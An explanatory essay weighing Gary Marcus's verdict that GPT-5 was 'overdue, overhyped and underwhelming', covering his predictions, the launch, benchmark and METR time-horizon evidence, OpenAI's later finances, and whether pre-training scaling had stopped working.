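# Gary Marcus's verdict on GPT-5: "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming"

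## What did Marcus predict about GPT-5, and what did he say when it came out?

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released GPT-5, the long-awaited successor to its model GPT-4. Two days later the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming" in the headline of a newsletter post. Marcus (2025), in *GPT-5*, took the launch as confirmation of a view he had argued for years: that making language models bigger will not, on its own, produce general intelligence. The post drew more than 163,000 views, by the count he gave soon afterwards in *OpenAI's Waterloo?*

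Marcus is professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University. As a doctoral student at MIT, he studied why children say "goed" instead of "went". Some researchers at the time thought neural networks could explain such errors without built-in grammatical rules. Marcus concluded that they couldn't, and he has argued with advocates of neural networks ever since. In 2014 he founded the machine learning company Geometric Intelligence, which Uber later bought.

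### Training, scaling and AGI

GPT-5 is a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. It computes its output using many adjustable numbers called parameters. In pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in passage after passage, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right token more likely. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems. For GPT-4, this included reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the model further using people's judgements of its answers, according to the OpenAI report that Marcus reproduced in *GPT-4's successes, and GPT-4's failures*. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport compares pre-training to building a car and post-training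 to souping it up.

Scaling means training a model with more parameters, more text and more compute, the amount of calculation used in training. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a model's error in predicting text falls as a power law in each of these. For compute, the error L roughly follows L = (k/C)^a, where C is the compute and k and a are constants fitted to the data. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the error by the same fraction. Some of these "scaling laws" held across more than seven orders of magnitude, as Marcus (2025) recalled in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, an essay for Fortune.

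The GPT series seemed to demonstrate the idea. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on 4.6 gigabytes of data, GPT-2 on 46 and GPT-3 on 750, according to Marcus's December 2022 post *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*. GPT-2 had about 1 billion parameters and GPT-3 about 100 billion, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. OpenAI kept the size of GPT-4 secret. GPT-3 could translate and do three-digit arithmetic, which nobody had programmed it to do, and many users saw GPT-4 as another radical advance. It was natural to expect a similar jump from GPT-5.

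Some people went further and expected artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, according to *GPT-5*, a University of Edinburgh commentary on the launch. Marcus describes it as a system that can take on arbitrary tasks, and he usually adds that people must be able to trust it.

### His case before the launch

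Marcus set out his objections to relying on scale in March 2022, in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay for the science magazine Nautilus. Kaplan's scaling laws track how well a model predicts words, and Marcus denied that better prediction amounts to comprehension. He also argued that these laws are observed trends and, unlike gravity, might not hold forever. He compared them to Moore's law, a trend in chip production that lasted for decades and then arguably slowed. He thought the limits might already be showing, and cited research in which models larger than GPT-3 had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

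Marcus based this on his view that neural networks recognise patterns and so do poorly on cases that differ from their training data. As an example, he described a Tesla in self-driving mode that failed to recognise a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of the road. He argued that symbols handle new cases better. A program that computes x = y + 2 gives the right answer for every value of y, even one nobody has tried, because the rule operates on the variable itself. Marcus therefore favoured neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or programs. He counted AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, as an example because it paired deep learning with a symbolic search through possible moves.

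Prominent people in the field mocked the essay. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wished for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic". Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, engaged with the argument in June 2022. Marcus had offered to bet that within a day of getting access to GPT-4 he would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander declined because he expected the same. But he argued that if each model answers more questions correctly than the last, today's errors don't prove that a larger model will still make them. Still, he put the chance that AGI would arrive without any further paradigm shift at 40%.

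Marcus held the same view after GPT-4 came out. In March 2023 he called it both amazing and a failure, quantitatively better than its predecessors but not different in kind. The next month, in *GPT-5 and irrational exuberance*, he said it was a safe bet that GPT-5 would resemble GPT-4, have the same kinds of flaws and be "somewhat better".

In February 2025, Marcus wrote in Fortune that pure scaling, his name for trying to reach AGI simply by adding data and computing power, had already failed after about half a trillion dollars of investment. He acknowledged that companies had found something new to scale, the computing time a model spends "reasoning" before it answers. He expected this to help in mathematics and coding, where developers can generate large amounts of verified practice data, but doubted that it would work as well in the open-ended real world.

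Marcus also suggested, with low confidence, in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* that the year might pass without a "GPT-5 level" model, meaning a huge leap across the board as judged by community consensus. Days later, in *AGI isn't coming in 2025*, he wrote that OpenAI was struggling to build a model worthy of the name GPT-5 and might well not release one that year.

### The seven predictions

By late July 2025, about two weeks before the launch, Marcus believed that GPT-5 really was coming. Marcus, in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-5*, began with praise. The new model would be a lot better than GPT-4, he wrote; it would blow minds and "totally eclipse" its predecessor. Then came seven "darker predictions":

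1. GPT-5 would still be a bull in a china shop, "reckless and hard to control". It would make a significant number of stupid errors, and users would find it hard to tell in advance when.
2. Its reasoning about the physical, psychological and mathematical world would remain unreliable. It would solve many individual items from earlier benchmarks but trip up in longer and more complex scenarios.
3. Hallucinations, meaning fluent falsehoods, would still be common and easy to induce, which would increase the risk of misinformation. Guardrails would be too weak in some cases and too strong in others.
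4. Programmers would not be able to connect its output reliably to other software, such as a database. People building virtual assistants and agents would find that they could not map users' words onto users' intentions reliably enough.
5. GPT-5 by itself would not be AGI. Without external aids it would not beat Cicero, Meta's program for the board game Diplomacy. Nor would it drive a car reliably, or make a robot as versatile as Rosie, the housekeeper of science fiction.
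6. Alignment, the match between what humans want and what machines do, would remain a critical unsolved problem. People would discover concealed bias within days or months, and some of the model's advice would be very bad.
7. When AGI does come, large language models may turn out to be part of the solution, but only part. Scaling would help up to a point. Within a decade, "maybe much less", the field would shift its focus to integrating language models with other techniques, including explicit knowledge and explicit tools for reasoning and planning.

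At the end, Marcus disclosed that almost all of this came from his December 2022 post about GPT-4. He had replaced "GPT-4" with "GPT-5" and trimmed a few lines. In lines he cut, he had warned that the model would not be complete and trustworthy enough to give reliable medical advice, and predicted that bad actors would eventually replicate much of GPT-4 without its guardrails. He also added "agents" to the fourth prediction, which already mentioned virtual assistants.

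Marcus thought his predictions had been right about GPT-4, and he reused them because, if they also held for GPT-5, they would show that two and a half years of work had not fixed the underlying problems. "If all seven predictions prove correct", he wrote, the field should realise that it is time to move on. But the launch could not settle the seventh, a forecast about the direction of research with a deadline years away. When Marcus reviewed the 2022 version of the list at the start of 2025, he marked that prediction as still pending.

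Marcus also didn't say in the list how large an advance GPT-5 would be. He addressed that only in the opening praise, where he compared GPT-5 with GPT-4, which had come out in March 2023.

### What he wrote on 7 and 9 August

Marcus's first response, *GPT-5 hot take*, came on launch day and was short and fairly mild. He credited OpenAI with "good progress on many fronts" and good pricing, but wrote that GPT-5 was still part of the pack and obviously not AGI. His main evidence was that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored higher on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles meant to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. OpenAI had left that comparison out of its livestream, and at least two of the graphs it showed had bars that did not match their numbers. Marcus stood by his July predictions because none of the problems he had listed appeared to have gone away. He left questions about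 real-world performance open.

The post of 9 August is longer and much angrier. Much of it is about Altman, whom Marcus accused of overpromising. At the launch, Altman had compared GPT-3 to a high-school student, GPT-4o to a college student and GPT-5 to a PhD-level expert in any field. In January, he had written that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. Marcus thought that without these claims, people might have been content with another incremental update.

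Marcus considered GPT-5 an incremental update. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each struck people as a radical advance, whereas GPT-5 was "barely better" than the month-old Grok 4, and worse on ARC-AGI-2. In July he had compared GPT-5 with GPT-4, but now he was comparing it with the best rival models of that summer, so he could call it a small step without taking back his forecast that it would eclipse GPT-4.

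He then claimed that GPT-5 failed in the same ways as its predecessors. It broke the rules of chess, lost track of parts and wholes in images, and still hallucinated. He tested it himself for about an hour, but much of his evidence came from errors that other people had posted within hours of the release or sent to him.

Marcus turned for an explanation to a new study from Arizona State University, which he called the real news of the week. According to the study, chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, breaks down beyond the training data. Marcus connected this with distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is later given, which he had been writing about since 1998. He thought this problem explained why one company after another had failed to build the model everyone had expected GPT-5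 to be, and said the pattern was "not an accident."

Marcus called the idea that scaling alone might lead to AGI a hypothesis, and wrote that no hypothesis had ever received more funding or more benefit of the doubt. He considered it finished. As an alternative, he asked only that people give "a chance" to neurosymbolic AI with explicit world models, which are lasting internal representations of things and how they behave. In the next sentence, he made the stronger claim that only systems that can reason about such representations will have "a genuine shot at AGI".

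Marcus also questioned OpenAI's commercial position. He argued that it no longer had a clear technical lead and had lost many of its best people, some of whom left to found competitors. It was also cutting prices while still making no profit. He thought its valuation would suffer in a rational world, but found it "hard to know" whether its brand and ease of use could sustain a value of $300–500 billion.

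Marcus conceded that GPT-5 was "not a terrible model". It had answered several of his first questions correctly, and in his own trials it failed badly only when he turned to images. He also said the prediction he had got "most deeply wrong" was that OpenAI, with so much at stake, would save the name GPT-5 for something truly remarkable. He was admitting a mistake about branding, not capability, since by the definition he had given in January, a "GPT-5 level" model had still not appeared.

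### What he meant by a wall

"Pure scaling will not reach AGI" and "progress has hit a wall" could each be true without the other. The claim about scaling could still be true after years of rapid improvement, provided that the decisive gains came from something other than more data and compute. Progress could also stall for lack of money or chips, even if scaling would have worked in the end.

Marcus asserted both on 9 August, but he gave the second an unusual meaning. He wrote that hitting a wall means "real progress on some dimensions, but stuck in place on others". He thought GPT-5 was stuck on chess, reasoning and vision, among other things, and that it sometimes failed at counting and basic mathematics. By this definition, a model can improve a great deal and still have hit a wall if it keeps making the same kinds of mistake. Marcus did not say how rare a mistake must become before it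 no longer counts.

He knew the phrase invited a broader reading. In March 2024, he revisited his Nautilus essay in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* and acknowledged "obvious and immense progress" since its publication. He said he would slightly soften the title to make clear that progress in some directions does not mean progress in all. He wrote that the essay had really been about the obstacles to general intelligence and why scaling would not be enough to overcome them.

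## Was GPT-5 as disappointing as he said?

Much of the anger that week was about how OpenAI launched GPT-5, and the launch did go badly. Altman had raised expectations very high. Before the livestream he posted a Star Wars still of the Death Star, which drew almost six million views, according to Marcus. During the livestream, OpenAI promised a PhD-level expert and showed the faulty charts. Programmers on the forum Hacker News criticized its live demonstration of the Bernoulli effect, the link between a fluid's speed and its pressure.

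### A bad launch

In ChatGPT, GPT-5 was a family of models, though many users assumed it was just one. Some of the models were fast and cheap, others were slower and better at reasoning, and a router sent each question to one of them. Goldman (2025) reports in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that Altman wanted to get rid of the old menu of models, which he called a "very confusing mess".

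GPT-5's router broke on launch day. In a statement on 8 August, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, Altman said the router had been out of action for "a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. Altman had an obvious interest in blaming the router. But if he was right, some of the blunders that people posted in the first hours, which Marcus used as evidence, came from a weaker model than the one OpenAI had advertised. Nobody outside the company could tell how many, because ChatGPT did not clearly show which model had answered, though OpenAI promised to change that.

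The company also removed eight older models from ChatGPT without notice when GPT-5 arrived, including GPT-4o, which had been the default for most users. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, reports that many users complained on Reddit and that Altman agreed within a day to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August, it was available to all paying users. Altman later conceded that removing models people relied on so suddenly "was a mistake", as quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

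Marcus wrote that 3,000 people "hated GPT-5 so much" that they petitioned for an older model. Newport put the number at more than 4,000. Either figure is a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users, and many of those who complained missed GPT-4o's manner more than its intellect. One Reddit user, whose post drew 10,000 upvotes, said its warmth had helped with anxiety and depression. Another relied on it for roleplay and "emotional nuance". These people had a real grievance against OpenAI, but their preference for GPT-4o's manner is poor evidence of how well GPT-5 reasons.

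Marcus also cited the betting site Polymarket, where OpenAI's chance of having the best AI model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% in an hour. But the bet was about OpenAI's rank among its competitors, so someone could bet against OpenAI while believing that every leading company's models had improved enormously since GPT-4.

### "Is AI hitting a wall?"

Within about two weeks, press coverage had widened from a disappointing product to the whole field. New Scientist reported that GPT-5's "modest gains" suggested a slowdown. The Financial Times asked whether AI was "hitting a wall". In The New Yorker, Newport asked whether AI might not get much better than this. He found GPT-5 "just fine", better than earlier models at some things and worse at others. He thought recent benchmark gains had not brought the large practical leaps of earlier years. Marcus told him that few companies seemed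 to find 2025's models much more useful than 2024's.

People in the industry were disappointed too. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, told Goldman that each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 had been a massive jump, but "four to five was not noticeably better." Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, told the Financial Times that people had expected something totally new and hadn't got it.

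The Financial Times was less careful with another source. It quoted Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, on why people might now focus on applications rather than AGI, but left out his next sentence, in which he described the technology as "still proceeding very rapidly". The newspaper restored the sentence after Brundage complained.

Marcus was delighted with the coverage. In *OpenAI's Waterloo?* he wrote that he had gone from villain to hero in a week and had rarely seen "a double reversal of fortune" so swift. But he added that a sceptical press did not mean investors had changed their minds, and that he would never count Altman out entirely.

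### The case for GPT-5

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, agreed with much of this. In *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* (2025), he called the release botched and overhyped, and accepted that the step from OpenAI's previous models was much smaller than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But he thought the models themselves were good. He considered GPT-5-Thinking and GPT-5-Pro, the versions that reason at length, clearly the best of their kind, and thought many people were judging GPT-5 by the quick version that ChatGPT gave ordinary users.

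His title refers to January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its model R1 and many observers concluded that China had caught up with America. Mowshowitz considered R1 an ordinary good model, well behind the best, which had benefited from an attractive app, good timing and a misleading story about how little it cost. He thought GPT-5 had the opposite luck. It launched with missing features, a broken router and a name that raised expectations too high. OpenAI had also already released GPT-4o and the reasoning models o1 and o3, which accounted for much of the progress since GPT-4, so people who compared GPT-5 only with the latest models missed that progress.

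The journalist Garrison Lovely's main argument in *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, published in Obsolete, was that critics were comparing GPT-5 with rivals a few months old but remembered GPT-4 as an advance on much older technology. GPT-3 had come out 34 months before GPT-4, and even the model behind the first ChatGPT built on technology that was nearly a year old when ChatGPT launched, so GPT-4 seemed like a sudden leap. After that, competitors released models almost as soon as they had trained them, and users saw the same sort of progress in small steps.

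Lovely therefore compared GPT-5 with GPT-4. On SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real programming problems, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% and GPT-5 solved 65%. GPT-5 could also take in about twelve times as much text at once and cost less than a tenth as much per token. He also explained why some older tests seemed to show a slowdown. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 scored 86%, so later models could gain at most 14 points.

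Lovely conceded that GPT-5 might represent some slowing from the pace people were used to, and that benchmarks can overstate how useful a model is in practice. He blamed OpenAI for much of the confusion. He thought the name GPT-5 would probably have seemed deserved if OpenAI had given it to the reasoning model it announced in December 2024.

In *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people* (2025), the forecaster Peter Wildeford called GPT-5 an incremental step on benchmarks and said the expert testers he trusted found it "meh". One of them, the mathematician Daniel Litt, saw no noticeable improvement in mathematical work. Wildeford nevertheless thought GPT-5 was in line with existing trends, and he kept his median date for AGI at 2033. He did think it was evidence against the hope that reinforcement learning would bring extremely fast gains during 2025, because if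 that were possible, GPT-5 should have been a much bigger improvement.

Neither Mowshowitz nor Wildeford disputed that GPT-5 was a small step beyond the models of that spring and summer. The dispute was over what to conclude from it. Comparing GPT-5 with Grok 4 can show whether OpenAI is ahead of xAI, but not how fast the field is moving, because Grok 4 was only a month old and was itself part of that progress. Marcus conflated the two questions when he wrote that GPT-5 was "just not that different from anything that came before."

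### How it scored

Marcus was largely right on the narrower comparison. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a single index. According to its page on GPT-5, the model ranked first on that index of the 136 models tracked at its release, with a score of 150, narrowly ahead of Grok 4 and an earlier OpenAI model, which both scored 147. On ARC-AGI-2, the visual puzzles that Marcus had singled out, GPT-5 scored about 10% and Grok 4 about 16%.

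Calling GPT-5 "barely better" than the competition was fair, if a little harsh. Wildeford noted that it scored slightly below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on SWE-bench Verified and about level with Google's and xAI's models on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions. It came first on a test of research and analysis, but by less than the margin of error.

Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4 is harder, because few tests stay difficult long enough to distinguish models released years apart. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has made the best attempt. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model is predicted to complete half the time.

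METR explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Researchers assemble a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pay skilled people to do them against the clock. For the tasks nobody has timed, they use estimates. They then let a model attempt each task several times and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the time a human needs. The curve can be written as

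p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, p is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people; the model usually finishes much sooner. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

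Lovely used METR's time horizons for the three models: 9 seconds for GPT-3, 5 minutes for GPT-4, and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The horizon grew about 33-fold (5.1 doublings) from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 27-fold (4.8 doublings) from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

| Step | Growth in time horizon | Months between releases | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | about 33-fold | 34 | 6.7 |
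| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | about 27-fold | 29 | 6.1 |

Lovely read the smaller multiple as a hint of a slowdown, while noting that GPT-5 had taken five months less to arrive. Accounting for the shorter gap removes that hint, because the horizon doubled slightly faster on the way to GPT-5 than on the way to GPT-4. The result also didn't surprise people who followed the trend. Wildeford's forecasting model had predicted 2 hours 54 minutes for GPT-5, with a 90% range of 1.4 to 4.4 hours.

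The difference between 6.7 and 6.1 months is much too small to prove an acceleration, because the measurements are rough. METR's range for GPT-5 was 68 to 281 minutes, and its range for GPT-4 was 2.5 to 10.3 minutes. METR (2026) later re-estimated many models on a larger set of tasks. The estimate for GPT-5 rose to 214 minutes and the one for GPT-4 fell to 3.5, so the growth between them was about 61-fold, or one doubling every 4.9 months. METR did not re-estimate GPT-3, so there is no matching figure for the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake in its estimates, and Epoch AI now lists GPT-5 at 203 minutes.

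A more serious limitation is that the tasks come with clear instructions and a computer can score the results, whereas most jobs involve other people and a good deal of background knowledge. METR found that models do substantially worse when a person judges their work as a whole than when an automatic test scores it. Marcus cited METR research of this kind in August 2025, and it is a good reason not to treat the time horizon as a measure of general intelligence. But it doesn't show that GPT-5 was much like earlier models. On software tasks, at least, GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 about as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

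### The reaction in Washington

Mowshowitz and Lovely were worried about GPT-5's reception in Washington as well as OpenAI's reputation. Two days after the release, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" and that predictions of mass job losses were as overhyped as AGI. Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate, didn't think GPT-5 had failed, but people in Washington who barely used AI were already asking him what would happen "now that GPT-5 is a failure".

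Lovely linked this mood to Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China, which came shortly after Sacks's post. The Financial Times reported that analysts thought Washington no longer considered AGI a risk and had turned to spreading American chips and models around the world.

Mowshowitz feared the same complacency but doubted that GPT-5 had caused the policy, since "causation doesn't run backwards in time". By the launch, Sacks had been talking about the AI race in terms of market share for months, and the administration had already struck a chip deal with the United Arab Emirates, so Mowshowitz's account fits the order of events better. The launch gave officials a new argument for a course they had already chosen, and perhaps made it harder for others in Washington to object.

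### What happened to OpenAI's business

Marcus was more cautious in his predictions about OpenAI's finances than in those about its technology. He thought GPT-5 was unlikely to lead for more than a couple of months. He also believed OpenAI's valuation should fall, but he gave no date.

Usage grew after GPT-5's release. Altman reported on 8 August that developer traffic had about doubled in 24 hours. OpenAI passed 1 billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). It later reported 1.2 billion, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026).

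OpenAI's valuation also rose, from $157 billion at the end of 2024 towards about $500 billion when GPT-5 came out, as Wildeford noted at the time. By late 2026 OpenAI was struggling to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after hoping around September to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, according to The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026). Even the lower valuation was two and a half times the top of the range that Marcus had doubted OpenAI could sustain.

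Marcus did much better on competition. By November 2026 Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, had overtaken OpenAI as the most valuable AI company. Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest stock-market flotation ever, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Landymore 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). OpenAI lost $13.5 billion on its operations in a single quarter. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier and about 20% below its target, according to anonymous sources cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini 2026). OpenAI replied that its advertising business was growing rapidly and that annualised revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter.

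Marcus expected a general collapse. In October, in *Could this be the Frontier Labs' WeWork moment?* (2026), he pointed to price wars with Chinese models, a $20 billion cut in OpenAI's revenue forecast and the delay of its stock market flotation to 2027. *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), published on 13 November, set out the fuller argument. Since 2023 he had warned that companies using similar methods and data would be unable to protect a lead, would compete on price and would struggle to make a profit, and he thought all of this had come true. Over six months Nvidia's shares had fallen 29%, Oracle's 35% and CoreWeave's, which rents out computing power for AI, 54%. To him it looked like "a bubble popping". He also admitted that high valuations had lasted "a *lot* longer" than he expected, and that his timing could be wrong again.

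It's too early to say whether he was right about the bubble. Shares in Nvidia and CoreWeave fell sharply again on 4 December after the report about OpenAI's revenue. But Marcus had cited Anthropic as an example of the decline, writing that it had hoped for a valuation of $2 trillion and would be lucky to get $1.5 trillion. It got $1.5 trillion, and by early December its shares were trading 45% above the offer price, implying a value of roughly $2.2 trillion.

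OpenAI's troubles in late 2026 also had a different cause from the one Marcus emphasised in August 2025, when he argued that customers were realising language models were nowhere near AGI. Forlini attributes them partly to a poorly received model, GPT-6.2, and partly to competition from Anthropic, Google and Amazon. Those companies were winning customers with their own large language models.

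## Did GPT-5 show that scaling had stopped working?

In *The Fever Dream of Imminent ‘Superintelligence’ Is Finally Breaking*, published in The New York Times four weeks after the launch, Marcus (2025) wrote that GPT-5 "shows decisively that scaling has lost steam". He called the model a step forward and granted that language models had uses in coding, writing and brainstorming. But he thought the strategy of simply making them bigger had failed, and he wanted governments and investors to fund other approaches.

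Marcus had more evidence than one disappointing product. OpenAI had spent billions of dollars and nearly three years on GPT-5, and people expected any further great leap from scaling to appear there. The field as a whole had spent about half a trillion dollars, by his February estimate. Marcus also wrote that Grok 4 had 100 times as much training as Grok 2 but was only moderately better, and that most people considered Meta's Llama 4 a failure although it was much larger than its predecessor. When three companies with different engineers and data all get disappointing results from scaling, the method is a more likely cause than any one company's mistakes.

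Llama 4 is a weak example, though, because its largest version, Behemoth, appears to have used only about 1.4 times as much training compute as the largest Llama 3.1. Epoch AI estimates that Behemoth used about 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps in training), while the largest Llama 3.1 used 3.8 × 10^25. The Behemoth estimate is preliminary and was made while Meta was still training the model.

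The hundredfold figure for Grok 4 is doubtful too. Epoch AI puts Grok 2 at 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a hundredfold increase would put Grok 4 at 3 × 10^27. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* treats even 10^27 as a dubious claim for xAI's largest run and mentions other estimates nearer 10^26. Still, Grok 4 is the best of Marcus's examples. Transformer reports that xAI pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model, yet it was not markedly better than smaller rivals. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University, told Transformer that xAI had "tried to brute force their way to a result". If he is right, Grok 4 supports Marcus's claim that compute alone is not enough.

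### How OpenAI trained GPT-5

GPT-5 is a poor test of scaling because OpenAI probably didn't scale it up. Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

Until 2024, companies typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September of that year, researchers found a way to make post-training much more productive. They had models write out their reasoning on many problems with checkable answers, then used reinforcement learning to strengthen the reasoning that led to correct answers. Tripling the compute for post-training now helped at least as much as tripling it for pre-training.

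Epoch AI illustrates the consequences with a hypothetical company that spends $200 million on pre-training a model and $2 million on post-training it. Tripling pre-training would cost another $400 million, compared with $4 million for tripling post-training. Alternatively, the company could use the new methods to reach the same overall performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training, cutting its bill from $202 million to $22 million.

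The real sums were probably larger. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 cost somewhat less than Grok 4, which cost around $500 million. Epoch estimated the tenfold saving in pre-training from limited data, and the saving varies between benchmarks.

These figures also cover only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 may well have taken more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are counted. But OpenAI did not put 100 times more compute into one model, so we cannot infer from GPT-5 what such a model would have been like.

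Marcus had some reason to suspect this. In his February essay for Fortune, he noted that OpenAI had implicitly admitted it would not reach GPT-5 purely by building massive clusters and gathering more data.

### Why it turned away from pre-training

When critics raised the point on X, Marcus replied that GPT-5 was surely scaled up compared with GPT-4, which was the comparison he had made. If it wasn't, he added, that was even more reason to think OpenAI knew that scaling had reached diminishing returns, because a company whose whole plan was scaling would be unlikely to stop otherwise.

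People much less sceptical than Marcus also took this question seriously. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who expects AI to transform the world fairly soon, drew a milder version of the conclusion that scaling had stopped working in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He believed that GPT-5's training run was much bigger than GPT-4's, but that it probably did not start from a substantially better pre-trained model. He took this as some evidence that OpenAI considered the returns from pre-training weak compared with those from reinforcement learning.

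GPT-5 didn't get a hundredfold increase in pre-training compute over GPT-4, partly because OpenAI didn't have enough chips. Such an increase would have required about 10^27 FLOP. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that a training run of that size would occupy at least 200,000 GPUs, the chips used for AI, and probably more. OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of 2025, and it needed them to serve ChatGPT's users and run experiments. Tying up about half of them for three months "would be pretty irresponsible", Josh You said.

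OpenAI was also short of time. Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding, and people had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023. Applying the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have been slow, because experiments on larger models take longer and cost more. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI therefore pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

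Neither shortage is evidence against pre-training itself, but Marcus was partly right about its returns. In 2025, an extra dollar spent on pre-training improved a model less than an extra dollar spent on reinforcement learning. You believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic, and regarded this as "a big disaster".

But this could happen without the scaling laws breaking down, because each tenfold step in compute costs ten times as much as the one before. If one step takes a company from $20 million to $200 million, the next takes it to $2 billion. A company that discovers a cheaper way to improve its models will use that first, even if the expensive way still works as predicted. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, thought this had happened. He wrote that pre-training wasn't dead but "waiting for reasoning to catch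 up".

### GPT-4.5 as a test

GPT-4.5 is a better test than GPT-5 of whether pre-training still worked. OpenAI presented it as the next step in scaling up pre-training, and Epoch AI thinks it was probably an earlier attempt at a model called GPT-5. It was not a success. The much cheaper reasoning model o3-mini outperformed it on some tests, and within a month and a half OpenAI announced plans to withdraw GPT-4.5.

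Chow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* examines whether GPT-4.5 nevertheless performed as well as a model of its size should. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months in 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Because they came out so close together, Chow assumes that Meta's methods hardly changed between them and that the differences in their scores come mainly from compute. Chow fitted a curve to those scores and extended it to a model with ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute. GPT-4.5's scores were on or above the curve.

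The tenfold figure is plausible. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. According to leaked data, it trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. An H100 has roughly the computing power of three A100s. On those numbers, training GPT-4.5 took between 5 and 20 times as much compute as training GPT-4.

A weakness in Chow's comparison is that it uses scores from finished models. As one reader commented under the post, post-training became more effective between 2023 and 2025, and perhaps more focused on the benchmarks, so it may account for some of the apparent gain from size. Only the companies have the models from before post-training, which would be needed to settle this.

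Even so, it's the most direct evidence from that period, and it counts against Marcus's conclusion. Scaling delivered about as much improvement as the trend predicted. People were disappointed because a tenfold increase yields less improvement than the hundredfold increases of earlier generations, and because GPT-4o and the reasoning models had already given them much of the improvement by other means. Marcus could fairly respond that staying on trend doesn't guarantee reaching AGI. But he held that view before GPT-5, and it doesn't depend on scaling having become less effective.

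### What forecasters concluded

Greenblatt had thought it fairly plausible that AI would improve extremely fast in 2025, with METR's time horizon reaching eight hours by August. GPT-5's was a little over two hours. He cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

However, he did not find that progress had stalled. He estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer term. The speed-up might have been a one-time jump from OpenAI's o3. He expected the time horizon to double about every 170 days from then on, and thought the steady pace made it less likely that progress had levelled off shortly after GPT-4.

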